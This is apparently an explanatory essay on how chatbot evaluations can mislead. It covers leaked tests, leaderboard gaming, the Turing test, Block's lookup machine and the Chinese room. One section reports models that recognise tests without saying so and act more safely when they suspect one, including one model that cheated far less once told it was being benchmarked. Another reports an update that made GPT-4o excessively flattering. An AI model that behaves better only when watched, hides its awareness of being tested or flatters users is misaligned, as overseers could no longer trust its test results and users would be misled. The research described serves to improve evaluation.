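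Conversations are much less repetitive. Talwar also cites a finding that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks, which suggests that use is more concentrated than it looks. But two prompts in the same task can need completely different answers. For example, a cover letter memorized for one request won't work for the next. An evaluator can therefore treat a task as a single input only if success on one prompt predicts success on the others.

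When a short list can't cover most of use, the evaluator can ask the model extra questions. These can be new inputs from real use, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answers. Talwar shows that this can work for some kinds of problem using a self-corrector, a method from program testing that uses a program's answers to related questions to work out the correct answer to the original question.

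For example, an evaluator can check a model's answer to 7 × 12 by asking for 7 × 112 and 7 × 100 and subtracting the second answer from the first. If the model has memorized 84 but can't multiply, those two answers will probably not differ by 84.

Few questions in a conversation are related to one another so exactly. A rougher check is to ask for the price of a monthly pass in several ways. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but a chatbot that always gives last year's price would pass. In multiple-choice tests, evaluators can shuffle the options, which Talwar compares to self-correction. Talwar cites a study in which shuffling significantly lowered models' scores on several benchmarks.

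A leaked test may still rank systems correctly even if it makes each system's own score misleading, as can also happen with inconsistent raters. Talwar cites work on image-recognition models, which scored noticeably lower on new images than on an old benchmark but stayed in largely the same order.

### Scores that become targets

A developer can raise a score without seeing the test questions, by choosing or training a model to suit what the test rewards. Hobbs warned about this long before anyone used language models as chatbots. The best-known recent dispute is about Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard, which is based on users' votes.

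In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%.

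Private testing can raise a published score by luck alone. Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a chatbot, each on a different set of 400 conversations, and every version gives good replies exactly 70% of the time. The scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The best of the 27 would score nearly 75% on average, but only about 70% on new conversations.

The leaderboard's operators replied that Singh and colleagues got some figures wrong and that any company could submit models for private testing. They also said they published a score only for the model a company released, and that the paper's simulation wrongly treated the best version's lead as luck. They have a point, since versions of a model do differ and picking the best one is a normal part of development. Votes collected after the company has made its choice would show how much of the lead was real.

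Fresh votes wouldn't resolve the complaint about data, however. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data from the leaderboard could more than double its win rate on a separate test with similar prompts. A company with more of this data can therefore climb the leaderboard by fitting its model to the voters and their questions, even though its customers may be unlike those voters.

Meta's Llama 4 also showed that the tested model may not be the released one. In April 2025, an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, but the public version later entered at around 32nd. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer and that they would update their policies. They have since renamed the site Arena and started selling evaluations to businesses, including some of the companies whose models they rank.

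That same month, on April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become excessively flattering. According to OpenAI, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the new model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

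More test conversations of the same kind would probably not have prevented this. The trial used real users having real conversations, so it resembled later use about as closely as any test can. But it measured whether people liked the replies, which is a poor guide to whether they were good for them. OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A compliment that pleases someone on the first day may annoy them by the tenth, or encourage a bad decision whose results appear much later.

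### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, describes its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

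A model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and carry on as usual. It would also help to know how often the model considers it in real use. If it also did so in 96% of real tasks, the test might be a fair sample of its behavior.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A reader who searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would have concluded that awareness was falling.

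Asking the model directly may not work either. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, gave 11 small and medium-sized open models 400 prompts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked them which were which. Manek also built a probe for each model, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The table shows five of the models. The probe figure is the share of pairs, each with one test prompt and one real one, that the probe put in the right order. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

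| Model | Pairs the probe ordered correctly | Prompts the model classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 75% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59% | 51% |

Five of the 11 models did no better than guessing when asked whether a prompt was a test, although the probes could separate test prompts from real ones fairly well in most of them. A model may therefore contain information that distinguishes tests from real use even when its answers don't show it. The two columns measure different things, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. For each model, Manek also reported the result from the layer where the probe worked best, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so these results don't show that awareness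 changed any reply.

Someone reading a score mainly needs to know whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has mainly measured the awareness rather than its effect. Anthropic reported that internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

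One way to check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior is to increase or reduce that awareness and compare the results. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. If so, a model will look safer than it is in a safety test it recognizes.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found the same pattern in Claude Fable 5.2 but hardly at all in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The experiment used a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls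 the results very tentative.

Tests can also make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. In both, an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

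When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly. When they told the models what the test measured, performance improved substantially if the description was correct and worsened substantially if it was wrong. This may help explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line included both pieces of information, that the task was a benchmark and that it measured behavior.

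An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because the error can go in either direction. Awareness can also leave a test with far fewer informative runs than it appears to have. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests but suspects a test in 960 of them, and suspicion makes it behave better. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Forty clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000. The 40 may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

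Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids some of this guesswork, and OpenAI has started to track the difference between the two. Outside evaluators rarely have records of real use, but they can run the same test with and without obvious signs that it is a test and publish both scores. They should do this for ordinary conversation too, because the experiments on whether models behave differently when tested mostly gave agents a chance to cheat or break a rule. Those experiments are weak evidence about whether a chatbot answers a question about bus fares differently during a test.

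## Do good answers prove understanding?

A chatbot can give a good reply without necessarily having understood the question. Philosophers have argued since at least 1950 about how the two are connected, and most of them hold one of three views:

- Good answers are what understanding is. If a system can answer well whatever anyone asks, it understands, and there is nothing more to find out.
- Good answers are evidence of understanding. They make it more likely, but a system could give them without understanding anything.
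- Good answers are neither. Even perfect answers from a computer would give no reason to think that it understood.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, contrasts fluency in Italian with having a cold. Someone who has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian can't be faking fluency, because speaking like that is what fluency is. A child can fake a cold by coughing and staying in bed, because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ, that the child may not have. The cough is still some evidence of a cold. The dispute is about whether understanding is like fluency, so that good answers prove it, or like a cold, so that good answers are only evidence of it.

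Turing asked about thinking, Block about intelligence and Searle about understanding. These questions are close enough to discuss together, because by "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

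Typing hides voices and appearances, and the questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet and, after about 30 seconds, gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine in the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore rewards seeming human, which sometimes requires a worse answer.

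Turing allowed that a machine might think but still lose the game because it thought very differently from a person. He called this a strong objection to the game as a test, but saw no need to worry about it if some machine could win.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He offered this as a forecast of progress rather than a pass mark.

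### The case for judging by conduct

Professor Jefferson, a critic of Turing, said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same standard would leave us unsure whether other people think. Instead of arguing endlessly about this, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected most critics to accept the imitation game as a test rather than doubt that anyone else has a mind.

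In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) argues that in practice we all use some form of Turing test on each other. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, objects that we accept other people as thinking beings on sight, and learn from conversation only how well they think.

That is probably a fair description of how people treat each other, but it gives no guidance about anything that isn't human. Block, who rejects the Turing test, imagines meeting Martians who trade with us, make films we enjoy and write for our academic journals. We would have judged them intelligent by what they said and did. If we then learned that their minds worked very differently from ours, Block says, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent.

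*Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), an essay from 1985, defends the Turing test as a shortcut. It compares the test to a quick check of whether a city is great, such as whether a visitor on any given day can hear a symphony orchestra and see a Rembrandt. A great city needs much more than that, but a city with both will almost always have the rest. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians and renting a painting, so this kind of test works best when no town is trying to pass it.

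An unrestricted conversation is hard to prepare for because the interrogator can raise any subject at any time. To be ready for every question, a machine would need far more abilities than the conversation happens to use. Dennett thought people underestimated this difficulty by orders of magnitude. By this argument, good answers are strong evidence of thinking, but only if the interrogator can ask about anything. A program that only has to discuss one agreed topic can prepare for it.

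French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that free questioning can reveal even more. People build up a network of associations over a lifetime of experience, mostly without noticing, and an interrogator can ask questions that depend on it. French concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do, and that the questions could even reveal physical differences from humans. If so, a machine that thinks well but has never had a body would also fail the test.

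### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument that good answers aren't enough to prove understanding. Block began by improving the Turing test, because human judges are easy to fool. One program that fooled people was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

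Block therefore removed the judge and considered a stronger claim, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A team with enough time could, in principle, list every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine that stored the list could look up the conversation so far and send the next line, so it could reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
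4. That machine would have no intelligence.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence.

Block suggests the team might write the replies that "my Aunt Bertha" would give. If the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one and sends its second line, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of it, and Block says the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster".

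A critic could reject the fourth step and say that anything able to converse this well is intelligent, however it works. Block answers with a story in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is only copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Most people would stop admiring Jones's chess once they knew this, so they already accept that the source of a performance matters.

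*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, not its internal processes, makes it unintelligent. If so, intelligence could still be judged by behavior alone. One possible sign of this is that the machine couldn't discuss today's news, but Block points out that an intelligent castaway who had been away for 25 years couldn't either.

Block's conclusion excludes at least one way of producing answers, but it doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain, so the Martians could still be intelligent.

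### The size of the machine

Nobody could build Block's machine. If the interrogator types only 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, and the machine needs a prepared reply for every one. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, only one in every 10²⁰ conversations would fit. For an hour's conversation, Block discusses a larger estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, based on 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each of 100 sentences.

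Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. We can describe such a machine without contradiction, so the definition fails.

This objection works against defining intelligence as giving good answers, but it does much less harm to the view that good answers are evidence of intelligence. Wet streets are good evidence of rain, even though someone could have hosed down the whole city. An explanation of good answers that would need more material than the universe contains is even less plausible.

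Shieber developed this point into a defense of the Turing test, first in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). Shieber accepts that a system that only looks up memorized replies isn't intelligent, but argues that a conversation can show that a system is doing more than that. One part of the argument is about luck and the other is about storage.

A machine that typed at random could pass a single test by an extraordinary fluke, so the interrogator needs to run many tests. Shieber says that a system has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible series of questions. Suppose the interrogator picks *k* series at random and the system does well on more than three-quarters of them. The chance that a system without the capacity would do so well is less than

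e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

The storage calculation starts from an estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber generously raises to 10²⁰⁰. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations that a complete table has to cover, so the table outgrows the universe after roughly 670 bits. English carries about five bits per word, equivalent to 32 equally likely choices for each word, so 670 bits is fewer than 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (Shieber, 2014), Shieber shortens the estimate further by considering communication time.

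The same calculation applies to Llama 3.1 405B, a real language model with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, and log₂ of that is about 43. A complete table of this size would only cover conversations of up to nine words. In a longer conversation, the model can't be looking up every reply in a table like Block's.

Shieber concedes to Block that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He uses a fact about physics, as well as the answers, to rule out Block's lookup table. He also says that his argument defeats only Block's objection and that another might succeed.

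A system could also fall somewhere between memorizing everything and understanding. Block suggested that a smaller machine might do as well as most people by combining some stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, since people also misread questions, get bored and ramble. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out a system that has memorized a great deal and handles anything new badly. Repeated testing might expose such a system, but Shieber's error rates assume that questions are drawn at random from all possible ones, which isn't how real interrogators choose them.

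### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains a more sweeping argument:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rulebook in English. It explains which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the symbols that come in.
2. The rules are so good that people outside can't tell the replies from a native speaker's.
3. Searle matches the symbols by their shapes and doesn't understand any of them.
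4. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules.
5. So running a program isn't sufficient for understanding, however good its answers are.

The rulebook in Searle's room could be any program, including one more compact than a table of every conversation, so Shieber's calculation about storage doesn't affect the argument. Searle's argument applies to every program, not just the crude way of producing answers that Block rejects. Someone who accepts Searle's argument has no reason to treat a computer's good answers as even weak evidence of understanding, because the program already explains them.

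The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of Searle, rulebook and notes does. Likewise, no single nerve cell in an English speaker's brain understands English.

Searle answered by imagining that the person memorizes the rulebook and does all the work mentally. The whole system is then inside the person, who still doesn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the person's head now contains two systems, and that only the Chinese-speaking one understands Chinese. Searle objected that the only reason to believe this is that the Chinese answers are good, and the original question was whether good answers show understanding.

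That objection is fair, but Searle's own argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that if the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in that person's head does, and the systems reply denies this. Searle's underlying premise is that no system that merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent, which Shieber calls an "article of faith".

The example may also seem more convincing than it should because readers picture a person with a book. A model such as Llama 3.1 405B does roughly 800 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. At one operation per second, Searle would need about 25,000 years to produce one token. This is a reason to distrust quick intuitions about what such a system lacks, though it doesn't show that the system understands Chinese.

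More conversation can't settle this dispute, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a person's. An evaluator can still use a conversation to learn which questions a chatbot can answer.

### The Loebner Prize

Turing and Dennett assumed that the interrogator could ask about anything. The organizers of the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in 1991, limited the topics because the programs of the time couldn't have handled unrestricted questions. According to Abu Shawar and Atwell, ten judges each had 15 minutes to talk with ten agents, six of which were programs. The judges ranked the agents from least to most human, and the program with the highest median rank won.

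Joseph Weintraub won the first three contests. One winning program discussed men versus women, and another discussed liberals versus conservatives. A programmer who knows the topic in advance can write replies for the most likely questions, and judges can't test the program on other topics during the contest.

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Abu Shawar and Atwell report his view that Turing chose natural language for its "open-ended, free-wheeling nature", which the contest's topic limits removed. Dennett wrote more favorably in the foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), saying the contests had "driven important and unanticipated observations into the light".

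Apart from the topic limits, the ranking was a problem because one program had to come first even if every judge identified all of them as machines. The organizers gave the yearly winners smaller sums and kept the $100,000 grand prize for a program that passed an unrestricted test.

The organizers held their first contest without topic limits in 1995, and Weintraub won again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says that judges in the 1990s could easily detect the programs by asking fairly obvious questions. The topic limits in earlier contests had hidden this weakness.

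### Language models take the test

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online version of the test. GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 20% for GPT-3.5. People passed in only 66%, so the interrogators often mistook humans for machines.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran a version closer to Turing's. Each interrogator used a split screen to message a person and an AI system at the same time, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The researchers tested 126 psychology undergraduates, then repeated the study with 158 paid participants from Prolific, a recruitment website. They analyzed 1,023 games in total.

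All the language models received an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and details of the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

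| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 22% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators weren't just guessing. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups, so it passed the test as they defined it.

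Llama's result is less certain. Its 45% win rate among undergraduates wasn't significantly below half, but 49 wins in 108 games are consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 55%, so interrogators may have had a modest ability to spot it.

Interrogators would pick a perfect copy of a person as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which suggests that they noticed a real difference between the model and the people, but that the model fit their idea of how a person types better than the people did.

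The persona, a few paragraphs of instructions, roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without changing the model's weights. If GPT-4.5 understands anything, telling it to leave out apostrophes and claim little knowledge can't have doubled its understanding. Interrogators also picked GPT-4o and ELIZA as the human about equally often, even though GPT-4o can answer a vast range of questions that ELIZA can only turn back on the user. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

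Jones and Bergen reject the idea that the winning models relied only on simple tricks. They argue that superficial details can make a model fail but aren't enough for it to win, because it has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. Their argument would be more persuasive if the interrogators had asked harder questions, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The median game lasted eight messages, and very short replies gave the interrogators little to examine. The result therefore doesn't refute French, whose claim was about rigorous questioning.

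The interrogators' most successful methods were saying something strange and trying to override the model's instructions. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test fundamentally measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly measure intelligence. It shows how well a system can pass for a human stranger in a short chat, which matters for fraud and impersonation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot understands medicine needs different questions, and has no reason to want the chatbot to hide what it knows.

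### Why a relevance score is weaker evidence

Turing noted that examiners often use a one-witness version of his game, the oral exam, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. When the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, the examiner brings up Christmas. The witness can't prepare for these questions, because each one depends on the answer before it.

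Most relevance scores come from static tests, which fix the messages in advance and so don't allow this kind of questioning. Suppose a chatbot answers the earlier question about ibuprofen with "No, not with those tablets." A rater would probably give that full marks for relevance, but an examiner would go on to ask why not, whether a single dose matters and whether the same reason applies to another painkiller. A chatbot that had copied a line from a leaflet could score as well on the first reply as one that could explain the interaction, but it would have trouble with the follow-up questions.

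Fixed questions also make Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, easy to build. Shieber points out that the storage needed for a fixed set of questions grows only in proportion to their length, so memorizing a leaked test takes very little space. The calculation that rules out such a table as too large applies only when the tester could have asked anything.

Scores from live conversations are better evidence, since nobody fixes the messages in advance. But users generally ask what they want to know, not what would best reveal a misunderstanding. Even when a user asks probing questions, the conversation is stronger evidence for that user than for anyone else. Shieber compares a published exchange to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner and the system may have arranged the questions beforehand. Someone reading the transcript can't rule this out, and someone who sees only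 the average score knows even less.

A relevance test has one advantage over Turing's game, since the chatbot gains nothing by pretending to be human. An evaluator could keep the relevance rubric and let raters write two or three follow-up questions after reading each reply. Different chatbots would then face different questions, so their scores would be harder to compare.

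## What harder tests and internal inspection add

An evaluator can keep scores comparable by writing follow-up questions in advance and sending every chatbot the same ones. They can reword or reverse the original question, or require the chatbot to apply a rule it has just stated or check its own answer.

### Repeating, rewording and reversing

The simplest variation is to ask the same question again. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, reports each model's accuracy alongside its consistency, a stricter score that discounts correct answers the model doesn't give reliably. Consistency averaged 10.3 percentage points lower than accuracy across all the models.

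| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less consistent. Accuracy matters more to someone who will ask once, since it estimates their chance of getting a right answer. Consistency matters more to an evaluator who wants to claim that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, because a correct answer that the model doesn't repeat on the next attempt is weak evidence for that claim.

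Tests that slightly change the wording or context are harder to pass. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied tests of whether programs can tell which words refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he". The 1988 workshop's question about what "one" meant in the interlock switch report tested the same ability. Language models beat earlier systems on the standard tests, but often failed when Porada changed the context slightly, in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. Many of these models are now several generations old, so the finding is stronger evidence for the value of such tests than for how today's chatbots would do on them.

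Reversing a question can expose a model that favors one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion weights, whether proposed conclusions followed from sets of premises. It answered YES all 1,200 times and scored 50%, because half of the conclusions did follow.

When the researchers negated the question, which flipped every correct answer, accuracy fell to 38%. The model answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were about conclusions that didn't follow, for which the correct answer was now YES. Random mistakes would have split more evenly between valid and invalid conclusions. This pattern suggests that some information about validity was affecting the answers, even though most of them were wrong.

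An evaluator has to check that a variation asks for the same thing as the original. A reworded question may be ambiguous, and a negated one may be harder for people too, so a drop in the score could come from the new wording. Having people answer both versions would show how large a drop to expect.

### Stating a rule and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, though it correctly answered that they didn't when asked about the result.

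The researchers were interested in why exams work for people. They describe someone's interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 for each example the person would accept and 0 for each one they would reject. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions *S* can therefore be enough to rule out all the usual misunderstandings:

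if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a keystone. It rules out only the misunderstandings that people have. A language model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person does could answer every question in *S* correctly and still get other questions wrong. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

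Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to say whether an example fit the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

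The published failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is double the actual error rate because the researchers scaled it so that guessing between yes and no would score 1. The models misclassified about 28% of examples and got about 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the results look worse and harder to interpret. More seriously, it objects that the study had no human comparison group. Students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and people can often use concepts they can't define. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought no one who understood the concept would make, but didn't measure how often people make them.

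Without that measurement, the study can't show that the models' misunderstandings are unlike people's, but it does show that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use the concept. Models that also passed a few classification questions were only slightly more likely to get ten further questions right.

A model that misapplies a concept could have a mistaken but stable idea of it, or no stable idea at all. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by having models produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asking them in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

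The researchers then had each model write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades were not what they should have been about 31% of the time. In one case, the model wrote, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", answered that the two speakers were third cousins, and later rejected that answer. The answer was right, so the mistake was in the grading. But even an evaluator who knew nothing about cousins could tell from the contradiction that the model had made a mistake in either the answer or the grade.

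*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) builds a larger set of tests on the same principle, measuring how often a model's use of a concept agrees with its later judgment of that use. Such tests need no answer key, but they can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently. For example, a model that always wrote haiku with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and always judged that pattern correct, would get a perfect score.

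Mancoridis and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, but a related gap appears in later work. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what a story character knows or believes with how well they use that fact. For example, a model might correctly say that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, then predict that the shopper will put it back on the shelf. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, a Llama model recognized the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. The smallest gap on that benchmark was 21 percentage points.

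On a second benchmark, OpenToM, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. The researchers also narrowed the gap by changing how they questioned the models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's gap on one set of questions will appear on another.

### A street map inferred from answers

Varied questions can also test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained small language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each model had to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, meaning that a street ran in that direction.

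Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why scoring one move at a time isn't enough. Players drop disks into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. The test would make this program look nearly perfect.

Vafa and colleagues' harder tests use longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one must be legal after the other. If the routes end at different intersections, some continuation must be legal after only one of them. The models' predictions often broke these rules. A map reconstructed from the predictions had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. The models also performed poorly when forced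 to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

They reached this conclusion from outputs alone. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside three of these models, each trained on different routes, and found that the conclusion held for two. The table below shows how many of Manhattan's intersections and streets the researchers could read from each model's activations, and how often the model reached its destination despite detours.

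| Training routes | Intersections readable | Streets readable | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with variations | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The model trained on random walks contained a good map and used it. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues edited the model's activations to encode a different position next to the destination. The model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and when the researchers substituted random intersections, it did so in only 8% of trials.

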